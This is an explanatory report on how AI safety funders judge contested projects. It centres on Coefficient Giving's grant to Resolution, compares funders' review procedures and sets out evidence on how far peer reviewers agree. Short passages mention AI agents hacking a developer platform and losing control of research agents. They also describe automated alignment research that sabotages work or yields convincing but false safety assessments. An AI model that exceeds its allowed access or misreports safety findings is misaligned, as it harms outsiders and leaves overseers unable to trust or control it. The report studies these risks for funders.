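# How funders can evaluate rival safety claims about ambitious AI projects

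## What must a funder decide when experts disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous?

Much of the research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe depends on grants from foundations and government agencies. Experts disagree about whether some of the large projects that seek these grants are needed to prevent a disaster or would bring it closer. A project that divides experts in this way is a contested project. Its funder must judge whether the work will succeed, as with any grant, and must also assess a safety claim, which is a statement that the project will raise or lower the chance of serious harm to people outside it.

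Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, faced such a decision in the summer of 2026. In July it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that had launched the month before under the name Sequent. This was the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Resolution describes the grant as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

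### What Resolution plans, and why its founders think it reduces danger

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human control. Resolution works on aligning superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability. Its founders think companies may build such AI within a few years. Some of the founders come from the Institute, including its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. The others come from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

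Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several lines of research at once. One is scalable oversight, the search for ways AI systems can help people supervise systems too capable for people to check alone. Another is learning theory, which tries to explain what a network learns in training and how that carries over to new situations. AI agents would do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, while experienced researchers decide which questions to pursue. The founders say all of these lines of research could fail. They hope that any one success would give people better grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence.

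The case for the project starts from the fact that AI companies test alignment on existing systems, none of which is superintelligent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without racism, and it did so fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Its good behaviour had not carried over to a new kind of task, and Irving expects the move beyond human ability to be a much larger change than the move from factual questions to poetry.

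Irving also described experiments with human debaters that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. Two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know the answer. One winning strategy for the dishonest side was to make an argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could say that something was wrong but not where, and the judge had no reason to favor that complaint over a fluent argument. An oversight method in which AI systems debate before a human judge could fail in the same way, and Irving says nobody has a good solution.

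Researchers can use theory to study such failures before the systems exist. They can model a superintelligent system mathematically and ask whether a given oversight method would work on it. Irving said that nobody can currently prove that any method would, even in a toy setting. He also thinks theory is easier to automate than experimental work, because a machine can check a proof.

The founders also argue for independence from AI companies. If they find only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly, and they think that is easier from outside. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the project partly for this reason in *Import AI 461* (2026). Anthropic is one of the companies that Resolution might have to criticise.

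### The published doubts

Comments under Resolution's launch post were mostly friendly, and the founders raised several of the recorded doubts themselves. They know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, and they are not confident that automation will help in time. They also admit they may take experienced researchers from other alignment groups, and that their hiring plans could leave fewer openings for people early in their careers.

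The most detailed criticism of the method also comes partly from Resolution's founders. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system sabotages the work. Two of the four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution.

Their argument depends on a difference between capabilities research and alignment research. Someone who wants to make an AI system more capable can train it, score it on a test, adjust the training and repeat. Someone who wants to know whether a very capable system is aligned cannot release it where it could do serious damage and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal. People make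 systematic errors in such judgements. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Combining results is also difficult because they may share errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, all ten mislead together about once in ten million cases. If all ten rest on one assumption with a one-in-five chance of being false, they all mislead together one time in five. These numbers are only illustrative, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents with the same training to share more of their errors than human researchers do. They compare the people in charge of such a programme to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.

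Other critics address automated alignment research in general. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued that the scarce resource is judgement about which questions matter, that AI was unlikely to replace that judgement within 18 months, and that the field should stop paying for capacity to carry out experiments. This objection concerns whether the money would buy much. Resolution's founders accept part of the premise, since they plan to organise the work around people with good research judgement.

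In *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the alignment field, the researcher Richard Ngo described a gradual erosion of the boundary between alignment research and work that makes AI more powerful. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to him, sets out his list of the field's mistakes, which includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, "especially building automated alignment researchers". That criticism applies to Resolution's central bet, so if Ngo is right, the project could add to the danger by succeeding.

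### Four kinds of safety claim

These doubts and the founders' replies mix several claims that need different evidence. A funder can sort these claims by asking how the harm would reach people outside the project.

The work itself can be dangerous. A project could train a hazardous system, lose control of its agents, or let someone steal a model. A funder can check this claim best in advance, because the applicant can state what it will build, how much computing power it will use and who will have access. Resolution says it will do no large training runs, which would remove one risk, but it could still lose control of the many AI agents it plans to use. In July 2026, the month of the grant, OpenAI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face over several days. A funder can inspect the security plan for a project's agents beforehand, but can only estimate how the agents will behave.

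Ngo's worry is of a second kind, capability spillover, in which work meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. The claim is true only if the results help build stronger AI, reach people who build it, and are better than what those people already have. When Timaeus launched in 2023, years before it became part of Resolution, it acknowledged that the first condition could be met, writing that fundamental progress in its own theory could speed up AI capabilities. Asked about publication, Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default and decided project by project, and that its then-current projects posed no significant risk of this kind. Resolution, by contrast, intends to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for possible misuse.

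Automation makes the first condition easier to meet. A system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and discards the bad ones needs few changes to work towards a different goal. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that it may even work better on capabilities, because progress there has objective measures such as revenue, while people have to assess alignment with their own faulty judgement. The third condition favours Resolution, because AI companies already automate research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that develop training methods against problems such as deception, and the company released the software openly. Resolution's tools would add only what they do better than tools like these.

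Before making a grant, a funder can read the publication policy, ask who conducts the review and find out what companies already have. Nobody can inspect the results for spillover at that stage because they do not exist yet.

A grant can also speed up competition between AI developers, even when the funder wants to slow it. It might give one developer money, staff or a good reputation, and rivals might respond by moving faster. Coefficient Giving has faced this objection before. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it made a grant to OpenAI, mainly, it said, for the chance to influence the company's approach to safety and governance. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* later called the grant a bad one, but agreed that its purpose had not been to speed OpenAI up.

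Resolution is not an AI developer, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down now. The more plausible risk in its case is false reassurance. A company could read a convincing safety result, drop a precaution and release a system sooner. A funder can check in advance who would receive the money and what ties they have to developers. But it can only guess how developers would react, and it can't measure the grant's effect afterwards because nobody can observe how the AI race would have gone without it.

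Resolution's founders rely on the last kind of claim, that leaving the work undone would lead to harm. For the project to avert that harm, superintelligence must arrive soon enough for the work to matter, existing methods must fall short, and the project must find something that developers adopt in time. If a funder gives each condition a one-half chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the project has a one in eight chance of averting the harm. That may still justify a very large grant if the harm is a catastrophe. But the result is very sensitive to each guess, and only the last condition depends on the quality of the project.

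A funder can get some evidence on that last point before making a grant. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thought people should be most optimistic about automating work that they can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both, and hoped that this work would then help automate the rest safely. Resolution's pairing of proofs with experiments fits that description. A funder could therefore ask how much of the planned work has such checks, and how much depends on the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

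### Risk of failure and risk of harm

Funders often call a project risky without saying who would bear the loss. Risk of failure is the chance that a project does not achieve its aim, which would lose the funder at most the grant. Risk of harm is the chance that it harms people who took no part in it, and those losses can far exceed the grant.

A $2 million grant might pay a few mathematicians for two years to look for a proof that a certain oversight method works. If reviewers give them a 5 percent chance of success, the risk of failure is 95 percent and the expected loss is $1.9 million. The risk of harm is close to zero, because if the mathematicians find nothing, everyone else is where they were before. The same sum might instead pay for software that lets AI agents improve other AI systems without supervision, with a 90 percent chance of working. Almost all the danger of this second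 grant comes from the cases where the software works, but the usual standard would rate it the safer grant because it is less likely to fail.

A high chance of success can make an AI project more likely to cause harm, so a funder who doesn't assess the two separately may reject a harmless project and fund a dangerous one.

Failure can also cause harm if nobody notices it. If the mathematicians had published a flawed proof that everyone believed, a developer might have relied on it. For a project like Resolution, a funder has to consider at least three outcomes: the research works, it fails and people know it, or it fails but appears to have worked. The second can be useful, since the founders count a clear demonstration that alignment is hard as a result worth having. Bowkis and colleagues fear the third, which an ordinary estimate of the chance of success does not separate from the second.

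Resolution's announced terms for the $52 million mostly concern the risk of failure. Hiring success and computing needs indicate whether the organisation can use more money well, but an organisation could meet both conditions while its tools were making AI systems more powerful.

### How a grant is normally chosen

In the usual procedure, researchers send a funder an application describing what they want to do, why it matters and what it will cost. Reviewers, mostly specialists in the same field, give it scores or written comments. Then either a panel discusses and ranks the applications, or a programme officer, who works for the funder and can choose or recommend grants, weighs the reviews. The funder pays for the proposals above a certain score or rank, called the funding line, until the money runs out.

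The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which Irving's team ran before Resolution was founded, shows where such a line comes from. The scheme opened in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Irving reported that he and his team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries, found about 100 very promising, and were £13 million to £17 million short. The institute later announced another £12 million and a first group of 60 grants. If all 60 went to applications the team had found very promising, about 40 of those still had no grant.

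A funding line therefore moves with the budget. That is reasonable when choosing projects on merit, because more money should reach further down the list, but it makes no sense as a limit on danger. A project that threatens outsiders does not become acceptable because the funder has money left at the end of the year, and a high score for originality does not offset the threat. The funder needs to judge harm separately, whatever the project's rank.

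Coefficient Giving mostly works without an open competition. Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable funding, notes in its donor guide that Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator. With no ranked list to compare a project against, the few people who handle a grant have more responsibility for judging whether it could cause harm.

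### What happens if one funder says no

Refusing to fund a project prevents harm only if the project would not have gone ahead anyway. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60 percent chance that someone else would pay for the same work on the same terms. Refusing then removes only 40 percent of the harm the funder expects from the project, and only 40 percent of the expected benefit. People who want to approve a grant tend to forget that the chance of another funder weakens the case for paying for a useful project as much as the case for refusing a dangerous one.

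A refusal by Coefficient Giving to fund Resolution in July 2026 would probably have mattered a good deal, because it was the only funder at the start and few others could have supplied such a sum. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, made a similar point about another grantee when he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI safety infrastructure like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the size of the Resolution grant makes a similar claim about Resolution believable.

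The founders would have kept working on alignment without the money. Irving was leaving the UK government for family reasons in any case, and the group had considered joining an AI company. If the funder had refused, some of them might have done so and worked on similar problems with less freedom to criticise. AI companies would also have continued their own research on automated alignment. The funder could only affect whether a large independent group did this work, with an emphasis on theory.

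One funder's refusal will probably matter less in future. Berger said that if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and the new wealth reaches charity at the rate assumed in one forecast, donors could give away roughly $40 billion more a year. Much of that money would go to other causes, and donors may not give it quickly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists whose plans depend on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. While that lasts, many donors may follow the same few judgements, and one adviser's refusal could lead several of them to turn a project down.

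The first grant also affects the later ones. Resolution originally planned to raise $100 million to $150 million, and to prepare to raise at least ten times as much if the early work went well. The grant that Coefficient Giving approved in July 2026 therefore paid for results that other donors may use to decide whether to give $1 billion or more. By then the organisation will have staff, tools and a reputation, and will be much harder for any single funder to stop.

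## How do the main funders of AI safety work choose projects now?

Whether a funder stops a dangerous project depends on who must approve the grant and whether anyone must ask about harm before the money goes out. The main funders of AI safety work differ considerably on both points.

### The money and the people

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of the main funders. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, puts the 2025 total at over $400 million, presumably because it counts more kinds of AI grant.

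| Funder | Recent giving | Who assesses proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million or more in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | its own grantmakers, among about 70 staff who work on AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million in 2025, $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 | temporary evaluators, 12 of them in 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | about $20 million expected in its first round, in 2026 | evaluators whom donors choose to follow |
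| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3 million a year | a few mostly part-time fund managers |
| Alignment Project | over £27 million in total | the UK AI Security Institute's team and expert reviewers |

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is roughly right, Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget alone works out to $17 million to $33 million per person. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, so its grantmakers can't spend long on most proposals.

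### Coefficient Giving: an investigator and one approver

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving may publish a call for proposals, encourage an existing grantee to plan something bigger, or decide that a new organisation is needed and look for someone to found it. The funder started a programme called Project Tailwind in 2026 to find such founders. It also encouraged Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, to expand, and the funder's staff then recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

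The grantmaker then investigates the plan and the people, partly by talking to the applicants' former colleagues and to neutral experts. According to a guide from 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. They do fewer cost-effectiveness calculations than grantmakers in some other fields, and use them mainly for smaller questions, such as how many people would attend a conference. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the guide's author, so the author had little reason to exaggerate how informal the work is.

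Next the investigator writes a recommendation, and for a typical grant one other person must approve it. Coefficient Giving moved approvals closer to the investigators and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants it thought were clearly good enough. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. These changes coincided with larger grants, as most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

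Finally, a donor has to agree to pay. The donor is usually Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which can also say no and has stopped funding some causes that Coefficient Giving's staff worked on.

The investigator, the approver and the donor can each refuse a grant, but the approver and donor depend heavily on the investigator's assessment. Hazell said a big part of the job is arguing for good projects to senior people who lack the time or background to investigate them. An investigator who thought of a project, recruited its founder and suggested a larger budget is also badly placed to notice that it might be dangerous. The approver may be the first person to look at the project fresh, but will mostly be reading what the investigator wrote.

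Coefficient Giving has published criteria for its grants on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape AI. Staff consider the applicant's explanation of how the work will help, the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, and the project's cost-effectiveness and the size of the request. They weigh these "holistically", without fixed points. For awareness of risks, they assess whether applicants know what could go wrong and can decide what to deal with first. This tests the applicant rather than the project, so a careful applicant could pass with a dangerous project. The funder paused its open call for these grants in 2026, partly to free staff to find projects themselves.

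Its website lists many of its grants, though not all of them. It doesn't publish a general account of why it turns projects down.

Grantmakers consider harm even when no form requires it. Some told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants they now see as harmful, for example grants for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. Both examples involve damage to the AI safety effort itself rather than the capability spillover that worries critics of automated alignment research, so a grantmaker who learned from them would not necessarily watch for spillover.

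### The S-process: several evaluators and no common verdict

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's original engineers. In its S-process, temporary evaluators called Recommenders advise the donor separately, and software combines their advice. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve Recommenders took part in the 2025 round, which had a main track, a fairness track and a freedom track. Three of them stayed anonymous.

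To enter a round, an applicant normally needs a "speculation grant", which is early money from someone with a budget for quick decisions. A Recommender can also bring in an application that didn't get one. The Recommenders skim all the applications in the round and study some closely. For each project they evaluate, they write a note and draw a curve showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. For example, a Recommender might think that the first $200,000 would pay for an essential engineer, the next $300,000 would do half as much good per dollar, and anything more would be wasted.

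The Survival and Flourishing Fund has said that its grant amounts result from numbers that both donors and Recommenders enter. These numbers estimate the marginal utility of giving to each organisation, meaning how much good extra money would do. The fund publishes most of its recommendations, and applicants receive anonymous comments and can ask one round of questions.

The S-process is more numerical than Coefficient Giving's procedure, but the numbers express each Recommender's overall opinion. Recommenders don't have to follow a rubric for what to count. The fund's software includes a checklist of seven features of useful notes, which an AI system uses to suggest improvements, but the checklist concerns the quality of the note, and Recommenders can ignore it. A Recommender who thinks a project would speed up dangerous AI can lower their curve for it, but another can leave that question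 out, and the software will process both curves the same way.

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open this method to more donors. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone Commons says in *The commons without the tragedy* that its earlier software helped distribute over $100 million through SFF and a related programme, Lightspeed Grants. The launch summary, *Lightcone Commons*, invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

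Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them and say how much each should get before money goes to the next. Donors can make their own list, follow the lists of one or more evaluators, or combine the two. When several donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has a $2 million budget for a round and wants a project to get up to $100,000, while another has $6 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. The smaller donor pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger donor pays $75,000. The larger donor also pays the remaining $50,000.

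Before committing anything, donors can read all the applications, almost all the evaluations, and records of debates between evaluators. They can therefore see who objected to a contested project and what the answer was, which few other procedures allow. The public sees less because donors decide whether to publish their grants and evaluators decide whether to publish their rankings, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*.

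Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money donors give on their advice, and the platform takes another 3 percent. If donors give $5 million on an evaluator's advice, the evaluator earns $100,000. Someone who spends weeks showing that a project is dangerous earns nothing directly from that work, though it may persuade donors to trust them with more money later.

Nobody on the platform can veto a grant. If nine evaluators think a project is dangerous and a tenth ranks it first, donors who follow the tenth can still fund it. Habryka defends this as a way for people who strongly disagree to share information and costs. That seems reasonable for projects that may merely fail, but when a project could harm outsiders, it means donors receive the warning and are free to ignore it.

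These funders are also less independent of one another than they appear. Mowshowitz says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in SFF four times and would be an evaluator in the new platform's first round. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both on the provisional list of donors for that round. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both have much of their wealth tied to AI. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down might still get some of the same money through Lightcone Commons, but would encounter some of the same opinions there.

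### Small grants: an average score

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mostly makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It assigns each application to one fund manager, who studies the benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then score it too. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

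A closely related fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, uses the same scale and has published its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. Its managers look for a clear account of how the work will reduce AI risk, for past successes, and for a good use of additional money. They also value what a grant could teach other funders, and they accept a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough. The fund tries to screen out grants with too high a probability of large downsides. It names two examples, which are work that significantly speeds up AI progress and work that encourages complacency by making dangerous AI look safe.

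Those are close to the dangers that critics see in a project like Resolution. Of the written criteria described here, these come nearest to what a funder of contested projects needs. But *Our grantmaking process* doesn't specify how probable a downside must be before the fund refuses a grant, or whether one worried manager can stop it. If the worry counts only through the scores, the other managers can outvote the worried one. For example, four scores of +5 and one of −5 average +3, which passes a threshold of 2.9.

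In the past, LTFF was more open about its results than most private funders. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that from January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000, and accepted 37 percent of applications. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. LTFF now gives much less and hasn't published a similar report on its grantmaking for a long time.

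### The Alignment Project: a public competition

The UK AI Security Institute's scheme is closest to ordinary research funding because it has open applications and a funding line. Irving's team reviewed the applications to the first round.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports that the company later gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of a fund that by then exceeded £27 million. Grants usually run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects also get computing power and expert support. OpenAI's money paid for more of the projects that had already passed review. The company says its grant did not influence the selection, an important assurance when a developer pays for research that might produce unwelcome findings about its own products.

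The announcement says the proposals went through expert review. It does not give the reviewers' names or criteria, or say whether possible harm counted against a proposal and who could refuse one for that reason. Good reviewers of mathematics or computer science may still miss capability spillover if the review form only covers scientific merit. The £1 million limit gives some protection against the most hazardous projects, because that buys little computing power by the standards of AI companies, but a useful idea can spread even if it cost little to develop.

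### The case against informal grantmaking

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe criticized these funders on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Many AI safety funders grew out of this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Green-Lowe argued that the funders choose projects by intuition, without written scoring rubrics, and that their staff have almost no grantmaking experience outside the movement.

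He had a personal stake in the question. He led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), SFF, LTFF, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures had all turned down its requests for money, and the group had closed by the time he wrote. He also wanted donors to move money from research to advocacy, which was his own group's work. But he had spent five years at an organisation that ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, so he knew the kind of procedure he was recommending.

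In those competitions, a programme could earn, for example, up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and the organisers published the final scores. Green-Lowe argued that funders should calculate such a total and could depart from it if they explained why in writing, because people who never write down their criteria may simply fund what appeals to them.

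Green-Lowe's main evidence was the letters his group received. LTFF sent a standard rejection. Longview wrote that it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. Open Philanthropy gave some reasons, including doubts about the group's political skill, but no scores or benchmarks. Green-Lowe said donors eventually told him that other groups were more cost-effective, without saying which effects they meant or how they measured them. One SFF Recommender admitted mostly deferring to people in Washington.

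The letters show that the funders explained little to a rejected applicant. They are weaker evidence about what the funders did internally, since a funder may keep detailed assessments private. The claim that no criteria exist is too strong, because Green-Lowe himself cited Open Philanthropy's published list and LTFF's numerical scores, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's criteria are public. But he found no document at any of the five funders that sets out how much each criterion counts and what earns a high or low mark.

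He checked the experience of AI safety grantmaking staff at the five funders by reading their online professional profiles. Six had worked in charities or philanthropy outside the movement, but none seemed to have made grants there. He left out people who make grants in other fields, such as Carl Robichaud of Longview, who had run nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade. A count based on online profiles can miss people, and funders have hired since. The finding is still plausible, because 80,000 Hours describes AI safety knowledge as a basic requirement for the job. Some of the new training also comes from within the field. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026), Kim was writing a course on AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety.

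For contested projects, general philanthropic experience may matter less than Green-Lowe suggests. Someone who has run homelessness grants knows how to compare applicants fairly but has rarely had to ask whether a successful grant could cause a catastrophe. A background like Robichaud's, in a field where knowledge and technology can be dangerous, seems more relevant.

### The funders' replies

Green-Lowe sent his draft to the five funders before publishing it and received several factual corrections, none of which he thought changed the main point. Some of the grantmakers he quoted defended their methods. One LTFF manager said that no functional fund anywhere has formalised criteria, and that LTFF deliberately includes people with different principles. The first claim is false if "formalised criteria" means written scoring rubrics, since Green-Lowe could point to several foundations that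 use them. The second is a stronger defence, because a shared rubric could hide a disagreement about danger that separate judges would reveal.

Another grantmaker worried that applicants would tailor their work to the scoring. If a funder counted meetings with Congress, an advocacy group could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that a million-dollar grant is seldom worth cheating elaborately for. His answer is less convincing for a grant as large as the Resolution one. He conceded that with a billion dollars at stake, even well-meaning people would find clever ways around a short checklist.

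A third reply was that nobody can estimate the benefits well enough. Someone who worked with LTFF had suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. By 2025 the same person thought correct estimates were very difficult and funders mostly had to make qualitative guesses. Green-Lowe thought a rough number would still be better than none. But funders rarely learn what past grants achieved, so they can't check such numbers. A rubric would make their decisions more consistent, but it wouldn't show that those decisions were right.

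Habryka, who has also worked on LTFF, gave a practical reason for the lack of procedure. He wrote that few competent people want to make grants full time, so funds end up with many part-time staff, who take as long to vet as full-time staff and tend to leave sooner. Green-Lowe's own estimate suggests that Open Philanthropy, at least, could have afforded to pay a few people to design rubrics and explain them to applicants. That would have taken about half a percent of the more than $100 million a year it was giving to AI governance alone.

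### What a refusal means

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, had addressed part of this complaint before Green-Lowe made it. In late 2024 he wrote that outsiders could not tell from a refusal why Open Philanthropy had turned a project down, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Very often, he said, his colleagues thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or they had other priorities that quarter. He added that a grant did not mean they endorsed everything the grantee did.

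The donor's preferences can also determine whether a project gets funded. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was probably not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. His team recommended such projects to other donors, who could decline. In 2026 he added that even groups his team rates highly can lack money because nobody has had time to investigate their latest request.

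This makes Coefficient Giving's refusals almost useless as evidence of danger. An investigator may have found a serious risk of harm, the team may have seemed weak, or nobody may have had time to look. 80,000 Hours tells grantmakers to work out whether earlier funders passed on a proposal for good reasons, but a smaller donor considering an ambitious AI project that Coefficient Giving turned down can do so only if someone there is willing to talk.

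Funders sometimes have information about groups that other funders support. When Muehlhauser compared his team's work with SFF's in 2026, he said he had specific information that made him doubt some of the groups SFF had funded. He wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choice. A reader replied that it would be very useful to share such information with SFF. Sharing it would matter most when it is about danger.

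## How far do expert reviewers agree about the same proposal?

A grantmaker's warning to another grantmaker is worth more if other informed people would have reached the same view of the project. Most of the evidence on how often experts agree comes from ordinary science funding, where agencies keep the scores that several reviewers gave each proposal for its merit rather than its danger.

### Measuring agreement

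Reliability is how much reviewers agree about the same proposal. The basic measure is single-rater reliability, r, the correlation between two reviewers' scores. An r of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and an r of 0 means one reviewer's score doesn't help predict the other's. The value of r is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. At r = 0.2, that share is a fifth, and the rest comes from which reviewers were chosen and how each of them reacted to a particular proposal.

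Funders usually average several scores, which helps because individual reactions partly cancel out. Suppose we scale the scores so that their total variance is 1. The part that reviewers share then has variance r, and each reviewer's individual part has variance 1 − r. Averaging k independent reviewers leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual part by k. The reliability of the average is the shared variance divided by the new total, r / (r + (1 − r)/k). This simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

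reliability of the average of k reviewers = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and three reviewers, the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43, between their average score and that of three other reviewers. Reaching 0.8 takes sixteen reviewers (3.2 / 4), and few funders can find sixteen qualified people to read one application.

At 0.43, luck has a large effect on which applicants win funding. Suppose a funder supports the top fifth of proposals and the average scores follow a bell curve. If three new reviewers scored every proposal, only about 40 percent of the winners would win again, compared with 20 percent if the second set of winners were drawn at random.

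AI safety funders often rely on fewer independent opinions than this. At r = 0.2, the average of two independent reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.33. Coefficient Giving's investigator and approver fall short of that because their opinions are not independent. If all twelve Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had assessed one project separately, their average would have reached 0.75, but each studies only some applications closely. The r = 0.2 used here comes from science agencies, and AI safety grantmakers may agree more or less than that.

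Averaging also doesn't remove errors that reviewers share, so high reliability doesn't show that a judgement is correct. Low reliability is more informative, because if two groups of experts give unrelated answers, at least one group can't be very accurate.

### What funders' records show

Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond analysed 10,023 ratings of applications to the Australian Research Council in *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*. They found that a single reviewer's rating had a reliability of 0.21 in social science and humanities and 0.19 in science. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of 0.44 and 0.41 respectively. They later summarised their work in *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications*, where they called the failure of independent assessors to agree the "most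 basic, broadly supported, and damning" criticism of grant review.

*Chance and consensus in peer review*, published by Cole, Cole and Simon in *Science* in 1981, examined whether separate sets of reviewers would reach the same decisions. A later analysis of 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation put single-rater reliability between 0.18 and 0.37.

Expert reviewers still often disagree about the same proposal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* The reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders averaged three to five reviewers per application, which raised the reliability of the mean score to between 0.50 and 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

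Contrary to their prediction, Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members did. Specialists may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Either explanation would apply to a contested AI project, so a funder shouldn't expect consulting specialists to eliminate disagreement.

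In the Norwegian data, consistent differences between harsh and generous reviewers explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and a funder who adjusted every score for its reviewer's habits would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Training may help a little. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, found that a short training video raised agreement among 75 public health professors, but the professors were scoring summary descriptions, not full proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training that found no clear evidence that any method works.

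In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (2011), Graves and colleagues examined whether disagreement between reviewers changes who gets money. They took the scores that panel members gave in the 2009 round of Australia's main health research funder, redrew the reviewers at random many times, and checked which proposals would have won each time. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that 59 percent of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with a different draw of reviewers, and that only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications won in every draw.

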